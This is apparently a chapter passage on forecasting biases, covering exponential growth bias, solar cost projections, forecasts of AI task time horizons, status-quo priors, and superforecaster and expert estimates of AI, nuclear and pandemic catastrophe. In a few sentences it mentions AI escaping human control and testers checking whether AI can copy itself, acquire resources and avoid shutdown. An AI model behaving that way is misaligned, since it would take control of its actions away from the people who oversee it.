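Forecasters who reacted strongly to every outbreak would have been right about COVID-19 but wrong about others. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned of up to a million Ebola cases, but there were about 30,000. A review cited by Recchia and colleagues found that only 37% of published forecasts of deaths in that epidemic were within 50% of the true number. Four of seven forecasts meant as best cases were still too high. Alexander doesn't count the Ebola warnings as failures, because they may have helped contain the disease and a warning can be justified even if the danger never arrives. The warnings would still count as false alarms in any measure of discrimination, and memories of them may explain some of the calm in February 2020.

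H5N1 bird flu shows how hard it is to tell a false alarm from a sensible warning. In October 2025, Metaculus users' median date for human cases of the main circulating strain to pass 500,000 was June 2032. Taken literally, this gives a 50% chance of a large human epidemic within seven years. The four influenza pandemics since 1918 imply a chance of only about 22% over the same period for all strains together. The virus had spread widely in birds and cattle, which was a reason to forecast above the base rate. But only 16 people had answered, and being asked when an event will happen may lead forecasters to assume that it will. The absence of such an epidemic by 2032 would not by itself show that they were wrong.

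## Exponential growth bias and technological trends

Eurasia Group's mistake of treating the daily increase in COVID-19 cases as constant is an example of exponential growth bias. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) defines this as a tendency "to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". A person with the bias expects a compounding series to rise by nearly equal steps. Many measures of technology also compound, so if superforecasters share the bias, the sixth premise, that their habits suit unprecedented technology, is doubtful.

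### The experiments

Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to extend an exponential series to 1979. Ninety percent of them gave less than half the correct figure. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, describe a simple model that fitted such answers. If the true series grows by a factor of e^*b* at each step, people continue it with:

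assumed growth factor = α × e^(β*b*)

Here α is 1 or slightly more, and β, the share of the exponent that people take into account, is typically below 0.2. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, people would extrapolate a quantity that doubles at every step as if it grew by about 15% a step. After ten steps, they would expect it to have grown fourfold, when it had grown 1,024-fold. Showing people more of the series didn't improve their estimates.

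Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people made much smaller errors with decreasing series than with increasing ones. About a quarter of the participants who saw numbers answered correctly.

How growth is described matters too. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked highly educated people how far a disease would spread, giving some the daily growth rate and others the doubling time.

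| Information given | Correct answer | Median answer | Share with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% growth a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
| 26% growth a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |

The correct answers correspond to 974 cases growing for 30 days. At 26% daily growth, adding the first day's increase 30 times would give about 8,600 cases. The median answer of 15,000 was far closer to this linear estimate than to the correct answer.

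Mathematical education doesn't remove the bias, according to *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*. Logarithmic graphs, on which constant percentage growth makes a straight line, can reduce it. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 volunteers saw 20 days of a simulated epidemic and estimated the number of cases on day 30. They greatly underestimated it on an ordinary graph but did much better on a logarithmic one. In March 2020, Lammers and colleagues, in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, found that Americans underestimated the virus's growth over the previous five days by 45.7% on average. In follow-up experiments, calculating the growth in steps also reduced the bias, according to *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*.

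Stango and Zinman looked for the bias in household finances, using surveys that asked Americans how much they would repay on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments and what interest rate this implied. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 might say 20%, but the true annual rate is about 35% because the borrower owes less each month. More biased households borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman allowed for many other differences between households.

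No published experiment seems to have tested superforecasters for exponential growth bias. They might well do better than these participants, most of whom answered by intuition, because superforecasters can calculate growth in a spreadsheet. But they would still have to judge whether the series will keep compounding, and at what rate.

### Solar costs

Official projections for solar power greatly underestimated a compounding fall in costs. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, examined 2,905 projections, by nine modelling teams, of how fast the cost of installing solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and every projection was below 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year. Over a decade, 2.6% a year cuts the cost by 23%, 6% cuts it by 46%, and 15% cuts it by 80%. The International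 Energy Agency's cost projections were also consistently too high, even in scenarios with rapid innovation.

This resembles exponential growth bias but probably has a different cause. A fall of 2.6% a year already compounds, and the teams used computer models instead of intuition. Many of the models even included Wright's law, which relates a technology's cost to the total amount produced so far:

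cost = constant × (cumulative production)^(−*w*)

The exponent *w* sets how much each doubling of production lowers the cost. If one doubling cuts it by 20%, three cut it by 49%. But the modellers added minimum costs and limits on how fast solar could spread, partly to keep the modelled growth from being implausibly fast. Actual costs repeatedly fell below the minimums. The modellers knew that the cost reductions compounded, but they made the trend flatten too early. They intended their results as projections rather than forecasts, though governments used them to plan.

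A 2010 forecast of solar costs in 2020 that extrapolated the trend using Wright's law alone was far more accurate than any official projection made at the time. Way and colleagues use a version of this method that also estimates how uncertain each forecast is. Earlier researchers had tested it by forecasting up to 20 years ahead from past dates, using only the data available at those dates. Across about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, the errors were about as large as the method had predicted.

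The method forecasts costs for a given amount of production. When Way and colleagues tested it on solar, wind and batteries, they supplied the production that actually followed, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. The method also works best for technologies that are already improving steadily. Most technologies' costs have stayed roughly constant after inflation, so someone who expected every new technology to follow solar would usually be wrong. Carbon capture hasn't become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive.

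### The expert panel on AI

The best evidence on whether forecasters miss compounding trends in AI comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The panel still expected AI to advance, and its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040.

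In a late 2025 survey, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very hard programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert substantially underestimated progress, as forecasters had on the XPT's AI benchmarks. But the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved and 14% about two. According to a note beneath the post, earlier models had between them already solved three, so GPT-5.2 added only two new ones. The forecast was clearly too low, but a difference of about three problems is weak evidence of a general bias.

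A later question allows a better test because it concerned a measure with a long trend. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that these systems can complete. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled human, mostly by paying people to try it, and uses that time as the task's length. It then has an AI system attempt the tasks and fits a curve relating the system's success rate to task length. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success.

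Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would achieve by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 3.1 hours. With more than seven months of the year left, this exceeded the public's median forecast and was within half an hour of the other two.

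In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two of its forecasters lowered their estimates of the doubling time of METR's measure from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. The table shows several ways of projecting the measure forward from 1.5 hours over the eight months from late April.

| Method | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every four months | 6 hours |
| Doubling every seven months | 3.3 hours |
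| Repeating the last four-month step of 0.75 hours | 3 hours |
| Superforecasters' median | 3.5 hours |
| Experts' median | 3.4 hours |

The 0.75-hour step assumes that the horizon had doubled from 0.75 to 1.5 hours over the previous four months. The medians are close to what people with exponential growth bias would say, but even closer to the result of doubling every seven months, roughly the average pace from 2019 to 2025. A forecaster who compounded correctly but trusted the long-run average more than the recent speed-up would have given the same answer.

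Later evidence suggests that the medians were too low. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks, and progress on some kinds of work remained exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes how people predict time horizons from a general index of AI capability. His figures imply 80% time horizons of about 6 hours for a Google model and 9 hours for an OpenAI model by autumn, though these are rough extrapolations from the index, not measurements.

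### Other explanations for the low forecasts

The panel also predicted when AI would achieve 80% success on tasks of 8 hours or more. The median year was 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. The horizon would reach 8 hours around September 2027 if the progress they expected in 2026 continued to compound at the same rate, or in the summer of 2028 if it continued in equal steps.

The superforecasters' two medians therefore fit a straight line, as the bias predicts. The experts expected even slower progress, which bias alone can't explain. They must have expected growth to slow, as the solar modellers did. The superforecasters may have expected the same, but later or less sharply. An easy way to find out would be to ask forecasters for a doubling time as well as a horizon. A forecaster who predicts 3.4 hours after giving a doubling time of four months has made an arithmetic mistake,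 but one who gives seven months just disagrees about the pace.

Forecasters also had reason to doubt the recent measurements. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks half the time, but with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) wrote in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact, because the test had too few tasks that were hard for the best models.

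Equal multiples of task length may not represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone who suspected this in April could reasonably have expected time horizons to grow more slowly from 1.5 hours on.

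Naam objects instead that the benchmark exaggerates what AI can do in real work. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. His objection matters for judging how capable AI really is, but it doesn't excuse a low forecast, because the panel was asked to predict METR's benchmark. Progress was also fast on real tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

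Ajeya Cotra, a specialist who now works at METR, explicitly compounded the trend and still decided that her forecast was too low. In January 2026, when the record 50% time horizon was about 5 hours, she predicted what it would be at the end of the year. She calculated that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised her median to 24 in case progress had sped up. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours. She then raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours, as she recounts in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). If her revised view is right, her error was in the growth rate, and correcting for exponential growth bias would not have prevented it.

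### Why an S-curve looks exponential

The strongest reason to expect a trend to bend is that nothing grows exponentially forever. Sales of a successful technology, for example, usually follow an S-curve, growing exponentially at first and levelling off as the market fills. In the standard version, the logistic curve, the growth rate at any moment is:

growth rate = initial rate × (1 − current level / ceiling)

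When the current level is a small fraction of the ceiling, the term in brackets is close to 1, so growth is almost exponential. The table starts from 1.5 hours, with an initial doubling time of four months.

| Ceiling | After 8 months | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 5.7 hours | 49 hours | 89 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 6.0 hours | 88 hours | 435 hours |
| None | 6.0 hours | 96 hours | 768 hours |

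After eight months the three curves are nearly indistinguishable, even though one never passes 100 hours. METR cites this similarity as a reason not to fit an S-curve to its data, since tiny differences in the early measurements produce "wildly different asymptotes". Forecasters can't infer the ceiling from the trend, so they need other evidence to estimate it.

A ceiling far above the current level also makes no difference to a forecast for the next few months. For this S-curve to reach only 3.4 hours after eight months, its ceiling would have to be about 6 hours. The experts can't have believed that, since their median forecast was that AI would manage 8-hour tasks by 2030. Their answer for 2026 makes sense only if they thought the horizon was doubling more slowly than every four months.

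### Missed trends and missed discontinuities

When forecasters miss a trend, the information they needed was already in the past data. The solar modellers could have extended the line on a logarithmic graph. A change in the growth rate is harder to foresee. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026), METR estimated in November 2026 that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI's help with the research accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. A forecast that correctly extended the earlier trend would still have been too low. A discontinuity, such as a sudden breakthrough or an AI system escaping human control, might not show up in the earlier trend at all.

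Extinction is an event of this last kind. A forecaster can extrapolate how long a task AI will be able to complete in 2028, but there is no series of past values from which to extrapolate the probability that AI kills everyone. Exponential growth bias could affect that estimate mainly by making powerful AI seem further away than it is, and over a horizon as long as 2100 the effect may be modest. Suppose a forecaster expects a constant yearly risk of extinction once human-level AI arrives, and expects it to arrive in 2047, the median date among the panel's superforecasters assuming it arrives this century. Moving the date to 2032 increases the years of exposure before 2100 from 53 to 68, which raises an estimate of 0.38% to about 0.49%. To reach the AI experts' 3%, she would also have to believe that each year is about six times as dangerous. An early arrival might make each year more dangerous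 by leaving less time to prepare, but she would have to make a judgment about AI to estimate how much more, because she can't get that from a growth curve.

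## When a presumption of continuity is sound and when it is a bias

Without a growth curve to extend, forecasters have to decide how much weight to give the fact that the world has carried on so far. Superforecasters usually start with a status-quo prior. The sixth premise is that this presumption of continuity works as well for unprecedented technology as it did for elections and ceasefires.

### Why betting on no change works

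Tournament questions often come from headlines about upheavals that might happen. *Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)*, a post by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, argues that this makes people too ready to predict change, so a forecaster could beat most others by favouring the status quo. One question asked whether Marine Le Pen would drop out of the French presidential race before 10 April 2012, and she did not. Her party had reported trouble collecting the endorsements she needed, but it always did, and the problem had kept its candidate off the ballot only once, in 1981.

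The presumption also works over longer periods. In the 25-year study by Tetlock and colleagues, more than four-fifths of the questions about nuclear weapons and borders ended in no change.

Many warnings of disaster have failed too. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and they didn't. *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried more about AI than most of the others in the XPT. He says that someone who follows the headlines sees 75 years of hype about AI, with success always about 30 years away. Many of the other superforecasters suspected that recent progress was more of the same. Sceptics also remembered that the internet had done less for economic growth than people predicted.

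Presuming continuity can also mean expecting change to continue. Another tournament question asked whether the UN would report more than 250,000 registered Syrian refugees before 1 April 2013. The count was rising by 1,000 to 2,000 a day and passed 250,000 six months before the deadline, yet several of the participant's teammates had put the chance at only 75%. They would have done better to presume that the trend would continue. For AI, presuming that capabilities will keep growing at their past rate implies enormous change by 2100, unlike presuming that daily life will stay much the same.

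### What a record on quiet questions can't show

Scott Alexander has criticised rules of this kind with a story about a security guard, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his reply, *Rock is Strong*. The guard's building almost never gets robbed. Every noise he hears turns out to be the wind, so he learns to ignore noises. He is nearly always right, but he is useless as a guard because he would ignore a robber too.

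Selecting forecasters by accuracy score can favor someone who always presumes continuity over someone who looks for the exceptions. Imagine 100 questions about possible changes, of which five happen. One forecaster says 5% every time. Another says 50% to ten questions, of which two happen, and 3% to the other 90, of which three happen. The ten events she flagged happen at four times the overall rate. But her average Brier score, on a 0-to-1 scale where lower is better, is 0.054, worse than his 0.048, because 50% was too high for those ten.

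Superforecasters clearly do more than always predict no change. That rule would never raise an alarm, whereas superforecasters could catch as many events as ordinary forecasters with far fewer false alarms. This shows skill at spotting exceptions, but the questions left out very unlikely events. On rarer events, where the Brier score hardly penalises rounding probabilities to zero, the record doesn't show whether superforecasters can spot exceptions or just presume there won't be any.

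### Laplace's rule and the choice of comparison

A forecaster who wants a base rate for something that has never happened can use a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It assumes that the event has the same chance every year, and begins by treating every possible yearly chance from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Each quiet year then counts against the higher chances. After *n* quiet years:

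chance of at least one event in the next *m* years = *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

The answer for the 74 years to 2100 depends almost entirely on when the forecaster starts counting.

| Quiet record | Years (*n*) | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Human survival so far | 200,000 | 0.04% |
| Survival since the first nuclear weapons in 1945 | 81 | 47% |
| Survival since the arrival of a ten-year-old technology | 10 | 87% |

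None of these is a sensible estimate of the risk of extinction. Getting 0.04% requires assuming that the yearly risk is the same now as in the Stone Age, when nobody had nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or AI. That figure may be a fair guide to natural dangers such as asteroids, but it can't account for dangers that didn't exist for most of those 200,000 years.

The two high figures come mainly from the rule's starting assumption, which is even odds that the yearly risk is above 50%. With no record at all, the rule gives a 98.7% chance of extinction by 2100, and ten or even 81 years without extinction don't lower that enough. In 2017, ten years after the first iPhone, the rule would have given the iPhone an 87% chance of wiping out humanity within 74 years. People would have known this was absurd because they knew what phones do, which the rule doesn't take into account.

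Forecasters who disagree about AI often disagree about the reference class. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics of existential risk from AI, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were concerned about it. After eight weeks of discussion, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. The sceptics were "somewhat anchored" on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents.

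Both comparisons have weaknesses. Mammoths didn't design humans and couldn't test them first, and hardly any of the technologies on which the sceptics base their presumption could make plans of their own. A forecaster choosing between the comparisons has to judge which of these differences matters more, and can't settle that by counting past cases.

### Survivors can't observe their own extinction

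Even the 200,000-year record may be weaker evidence than it looks, because only survivors can consult it. If the risk of extinction had been 1 in 10,000 a year, humanity would have had about a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting this long. At 1 in a million a year, it would have had an 82% chance. Anyone looking back would find that humanity had survived in either case. If that is all an observer can learn from the record, it doesn't distinguish the two risks, even though survival would have been far less likely under the higher one. The same problem affects the argument that every past warning of human extinction was wrong, because nobody would be alive to observe a correct one.

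Ord and colleagues give the example of particle colliders, which physicists had argued were safe because cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and the Earth, the Moon and the stars are still here. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers would find their own planet intact even if such collisions destroyed most planets. They corrected for this with a model of when planets form. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that the risk from colliders was below 1 in a trillion a year. By then a collider at Brookhaven in New York State had been running for five years, and the case for its safety had relied on the uncorrected argument.

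Some philosophers reply that safer worlds contain more observers, so our existence is evidence that the risk is low. On that view, the long record is still just as strong as evidence. A more practical reply is to use disasters that leave plenty of observers alive. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether an estimate of extreme risk also predicts the right number of smaller disasters. Past epidemics, for example, can provide such a check.

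Observation selection can weaken the case for the 0.04% figure by removing evidence of safety, but it adds no evidence that the true risk is high. It also doesn't affect the superforecasters' tournament record, because people would have survived to score those questions whatever the answers were.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

As the public survey's 1 in 15 million illustrated, the chance of a flawed argument can dominate a very low estimate. Ord and colleagues express this in a formula:

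chance of catastrophe = (chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

A report might estimate a risk at 1 in a billion using an argument that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If the risk would be 1 in 1,000 when the argument is flawed, the overall risk is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate.

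The chance that a safety analysis contains a flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. One safety analysis for the Brookhaven collider took about 30 steps to reach the conclusion that the yearly risk was below 2 in a billion. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%.

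The objection that uncertainty could lower the risk as easily as raise it holds for moderate estimates, but not when an argument gives 1 in a billion, because almost any alternative is higher. The same reasoning would pull an estimate of 99.9% down. Another objection is that nobody could show that anything is safe, because no argument is certain. Ord and colleagues answer that independent arguments help, since if two of them each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million.

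They accept that their own argument could also be wrong. Even with a 90% chance that readers should take the report's 1 in a billion at face value, the overall estimate would be about 1 in 10 million.

The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI is too large for a one-in-a-million correction to matter. But a comparison with the past can also be wrong, and far more often than one time in a thousand. A forecaster might rely on the 200,000-year record but allow a small chance that the right comparison is the period since 1945, which would put the risk at 47%. If she gives the recent period a weight of about 0.7%, her estimate is 0.38%. A weight of about 6% raises it to 3%, the AI experts' median. The exact weights mean little because the 47% isn't credible, but the example shows that two people can both be very confident in continuity and still give estimates that differ by a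 factor of eight.

### How often technology jumps

The history of technology gives some idea of how often trends break. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, measures a jump by how many years it put progress ahead of the old rate. If a quantity had been growing by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 in five years, the jump would be 95 years, because the same rise would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Of the 38 trends examined, 20 had a jump of at least ten years and 15 had one of at least a century. In 12 of the 38 trends (32%), a jump of at least a century was also a clear break from the earlier pattern.

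AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so 32% is a rough upper limit. *A prior for technological discontinuities* counts big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies, and its author assumes that about a third of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would make the share 8%. Both percentages cover long histories. The trends in AI Impacts' study averaged 0.001 large, clear jumps a year, which gives a single trend about a 7% chance of one in 74 years.

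*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events behind the largest clear jumps. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Other jumps had little effect on the world. The steamship *Great Eastern*, for example, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. It was 400 years ahead of a steady exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of an accelerating curve that also fitted the earlier data. The size of a jump therefore depends on which trend the forecaster expects to continue.

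People could have foreseen some of the jumps. A ballistic missile has to travel very fast to cross an ocean, and rockets were improving faster than aircraft. Grace points out that anyone following both trends could have predicted that the first intercontinental missile would be far faster than any bomber.

Smaller jumps are common. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied about 1.74 million records of electronic components. They defined a substantial advance as an improvement of at least about 26% from one observation to the next. In the 29 capabilities they examined closely, 78% of the periods of substantial advance lasted a single year. When they tried to forecast advances in 204 capabilities, adding data on competition between manufacturers and the range of products on sale didn't improve forecasts based only on the history of the best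 products.

AI might be less prone to large jumps than these technologies. *Discontinuous progress investigation* found no jump of more than ten years in chess programs or in AlexNet, the 2012 system that greatly improved image recognition. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that large jumps are rare in fields where people are already working hard on every part of the problem. A breakthrough on one part leaves the others as bottlenecks if progress requires solving them all, and adds little to the total if there are many separate routes to progress. But the paper also warns that a large enough paradigm shift could create new problems to work on and change the rate of progress.

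A forecaster who gives a jump in a new technology a 0.1% chance is therefore probably too confident in continuity. But she can't infer the chance of extinction from this. Of the ten events, only nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them made it much easier to kill a large share of humanity, and nobody has yet used them to do that. AI could also become dangerous through steady progress, without any jump.

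### Is scepticism a bias?

Some people who worry about AI think that others' scepticism is itself a bias. McCluskey says he couldn't get his fellow superforecasters to look closely enough at recent progress to understand why he disagreed. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* makes a similar complaint about machine-learning researchers, whose inaction it attributes more to an implicit sense that things go well by default than to confident beliefs about AI. Applied to superforecasters, the charge depends on four claims:

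1. They start from a presumption of slow change.
2. They learned this presumption, or researchers selected them for it, on questions where it usually held.
3. It is less reliable for advanced AI than it was for those questions.
4. They don't adjust enough for the difference.

The Forecasting Research Institute's study supports the claim that sceptics presume slow change. The claim about selection is more controversial. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that experts are more likely to be too pessimistic than superforecasters are to be too optimistic, because it sees no apparent reason for people who underestimate catastrophes to do well in forecasting tournaments. But a general tendency to predict no change would explain this, since it can both improve tournament scores and lower estimates of catastrophe. The size of this effect depends on how often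 the tournament questions ended in no change. Whether the presumption is less reliable for AI depends on the same disagreement about reference classes.

The evidence on whether sceptics adjust enough is mixed. When the XPT's organisers asked superforecasters to assume that human-level AI would exist by 2070, their median for extinction from AI rose from 0.38% to 1%. The sceptics in the 2023 study gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, close to the concerned group's 40%. Some of the sceptics considered even a 1% risk high. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says the sceptics' estimate of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1% if independent testers found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid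 shutdown.

The sceptics expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. But their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. Some of them argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that many tasks would still require humans. These could be good reasons to expect a delay of about 350 years, or the presumption of slow change could explain most of it. The institute says the gap between the sceptics' two dates needs more research.

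Checking superforecasters' calibration on questions about change would help distinguish bias from sound caution. If they give each of 200 possible technological changes a 5% chance and about ten happen, their caution is sound for that kind of question, but if 30 happen, they lean too far towards continuity. The 3% forecast for COVID-19 cases and the panel's low forecasts of AI time horizons suggest this bias, but these are only a few questions, and other forecasters made similar mistakes.

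Researchers could also test the presumption of continuity by giving forecasters disguised data on past technologies, ending just before some advanced abruptly and others stalled, and asking how likely each was to advance abruptly. A biased forecaster would give low probabilities to both kinds, while a cautious forecaster with real skill would give higher probabilities to those that did advance. The technologies would have to be well disguised, because anyone who recognised the atomic bomb would know the outcome.

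The sixth premise is therefore reasonable where forecasters can count past cases with similar causes, as they can with borders. For advanced AI, continuity is a defensible starting point, but the tournament record doesn't show how far a forecaster should move from it.

### Applying the same test to alarm

Specialists might have the opposite bias, a presumption of danger that nothing in their work corrects. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* makes this argument, noting that people who gave high estimates for one catastrophe tended to give high estimates for others, even when the dangers seemed unrelated. This suggests that a general outlook influences their estimates. Karger thinks the outlook may be a belief about how fragile or resilient the world is, which could make sceptics' estimates too low as easily as specialists' too high.

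Commenters on *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* offer other explanations. One noted that the XPT gave participants a list of earlier estimates of AI risk, mostly around 5%, and suggested that experts stayed closer to those estimates than superforecasters did. Another said that people who work on AI safety gain money and status by exaggerating the danger, though a reply questioned whether the XPT had recruited such people. Ord and colleagues similarly note that someone who wants to show that a project is safe, or dangerous, may build a risk model that gives the desired answer.

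Specialists could also be more concerned because they know more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe, though people who were already concerned may be more likely to study the subject.

Alarming arguments can be flawed too. The concerned group in the 2023 study put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps than the sceptics, who tended to doubt them. If an argument has five independent steps and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 33%. If the argument fails, AI could still cause a catastrophe in some other way, but the risk could be much lower.

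The same calibration test applies to alarm. If specialists give a 20% chance to each of a hundred dated warnings and only five come true, they are too alarmed. On a test of this sort, specialists in nuclear proliferation exaggerated the spread of nuclear weapons less than other forecasters did. Specialists in AI risk have no comparable record, but they do respond to some reassuring news. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% during the study, and three of the six members who lowered their estimates cited the greater attention policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after GPT-4's release. The group also said it would worry less if testers had found no dangerous abilities, such as self-copying and avoiding shutdown, by 2030.

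## Estimates of nuclear war and engineered pandemics

Superforecasters and specialists also disagree about dangers other than AI. Superforecasters' estimates may be too low mainly because they assume the future will resemble the past even when a technology is new. If so, the gap between the two groups should be small for nuclear war, since nuclear weapons have existed for 80 years, and large for engineered pandemics, which depend on biotechnology that is still developing.

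### The gap for each risk

The table gives the XPT's median probabilities by 2100, with natural disease and AI for comparison. Each ratio is the experts' median divided by the superforecasters'. The nuclear figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's post on nuclear risk, and the figures for disease from Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

| Risk | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Ratio | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Ratio |
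|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.85 | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 5.6 |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 2 | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

For catastrophe, the gap between superforecasters' and specialists' estimates widens as the danger gets newer. Superforecasters gave natural disease a slightly higher probability than specialists did, but gave AI less than a fifth of the specialists' probability. For extinction, the gap is wider for every risk, but for three of the four, all except engineered pathogens, the two groups' estimates differ by a factor of 5.6 to 7.9, whether the danger is old or new.

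That hundredfold gap is weak evidence. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey, so their median is the fourth-highest answer, and their 1% may just be a round number. The organisers worried that discussing these questions could spread dangerous information, so they kept them out of the main tournament. Participants answered them in surveys before and after it, without giving reasons.

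Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' median for extinction from engineered pathogens fell by about a factor of ten, while the experts' rose slightly. The Forecasting Research Institute found the same changes among people who answered both surveys, so dropouts don't explain them. The gap between the two groups' medians must therefore have been nearer tenfold at the start. Nobody wrote down their reasons, so it's impossible to tell whether the superforecasters had learned something or had just become more comfortable with very small numbers.

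### From catastrophe to extinction

Much of the disagreement is about whether a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone. Dividing each group's median probability of extinction by its median probability of catastrophe gives a rough idea of how likely the group thinks that is. Superforecasters' answers imply that about 1 in 54 nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, and experts' answers imply 1 in 15. For engineered pathogens, the figures are 1 in 80 for superforecasters and 1 in 3 for experts.

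Nuclear forecasts for 2030 show the gap growing with the size of the disaster:

| Event by 2030 | Superforecasters | Nuclear experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people | 4% | 4.5% | 1.1 |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10% of humanity | 0.5% | 1% | 2 |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.001% | 0.02% | 20 |

Only four nuclear experts answered the question in the top row. On a related question about nuclear use against a nuclear power or its ally, the experts gave about 6.6% and superforecasters 2.7%, so the groups may disagree about first use more than the table shows.

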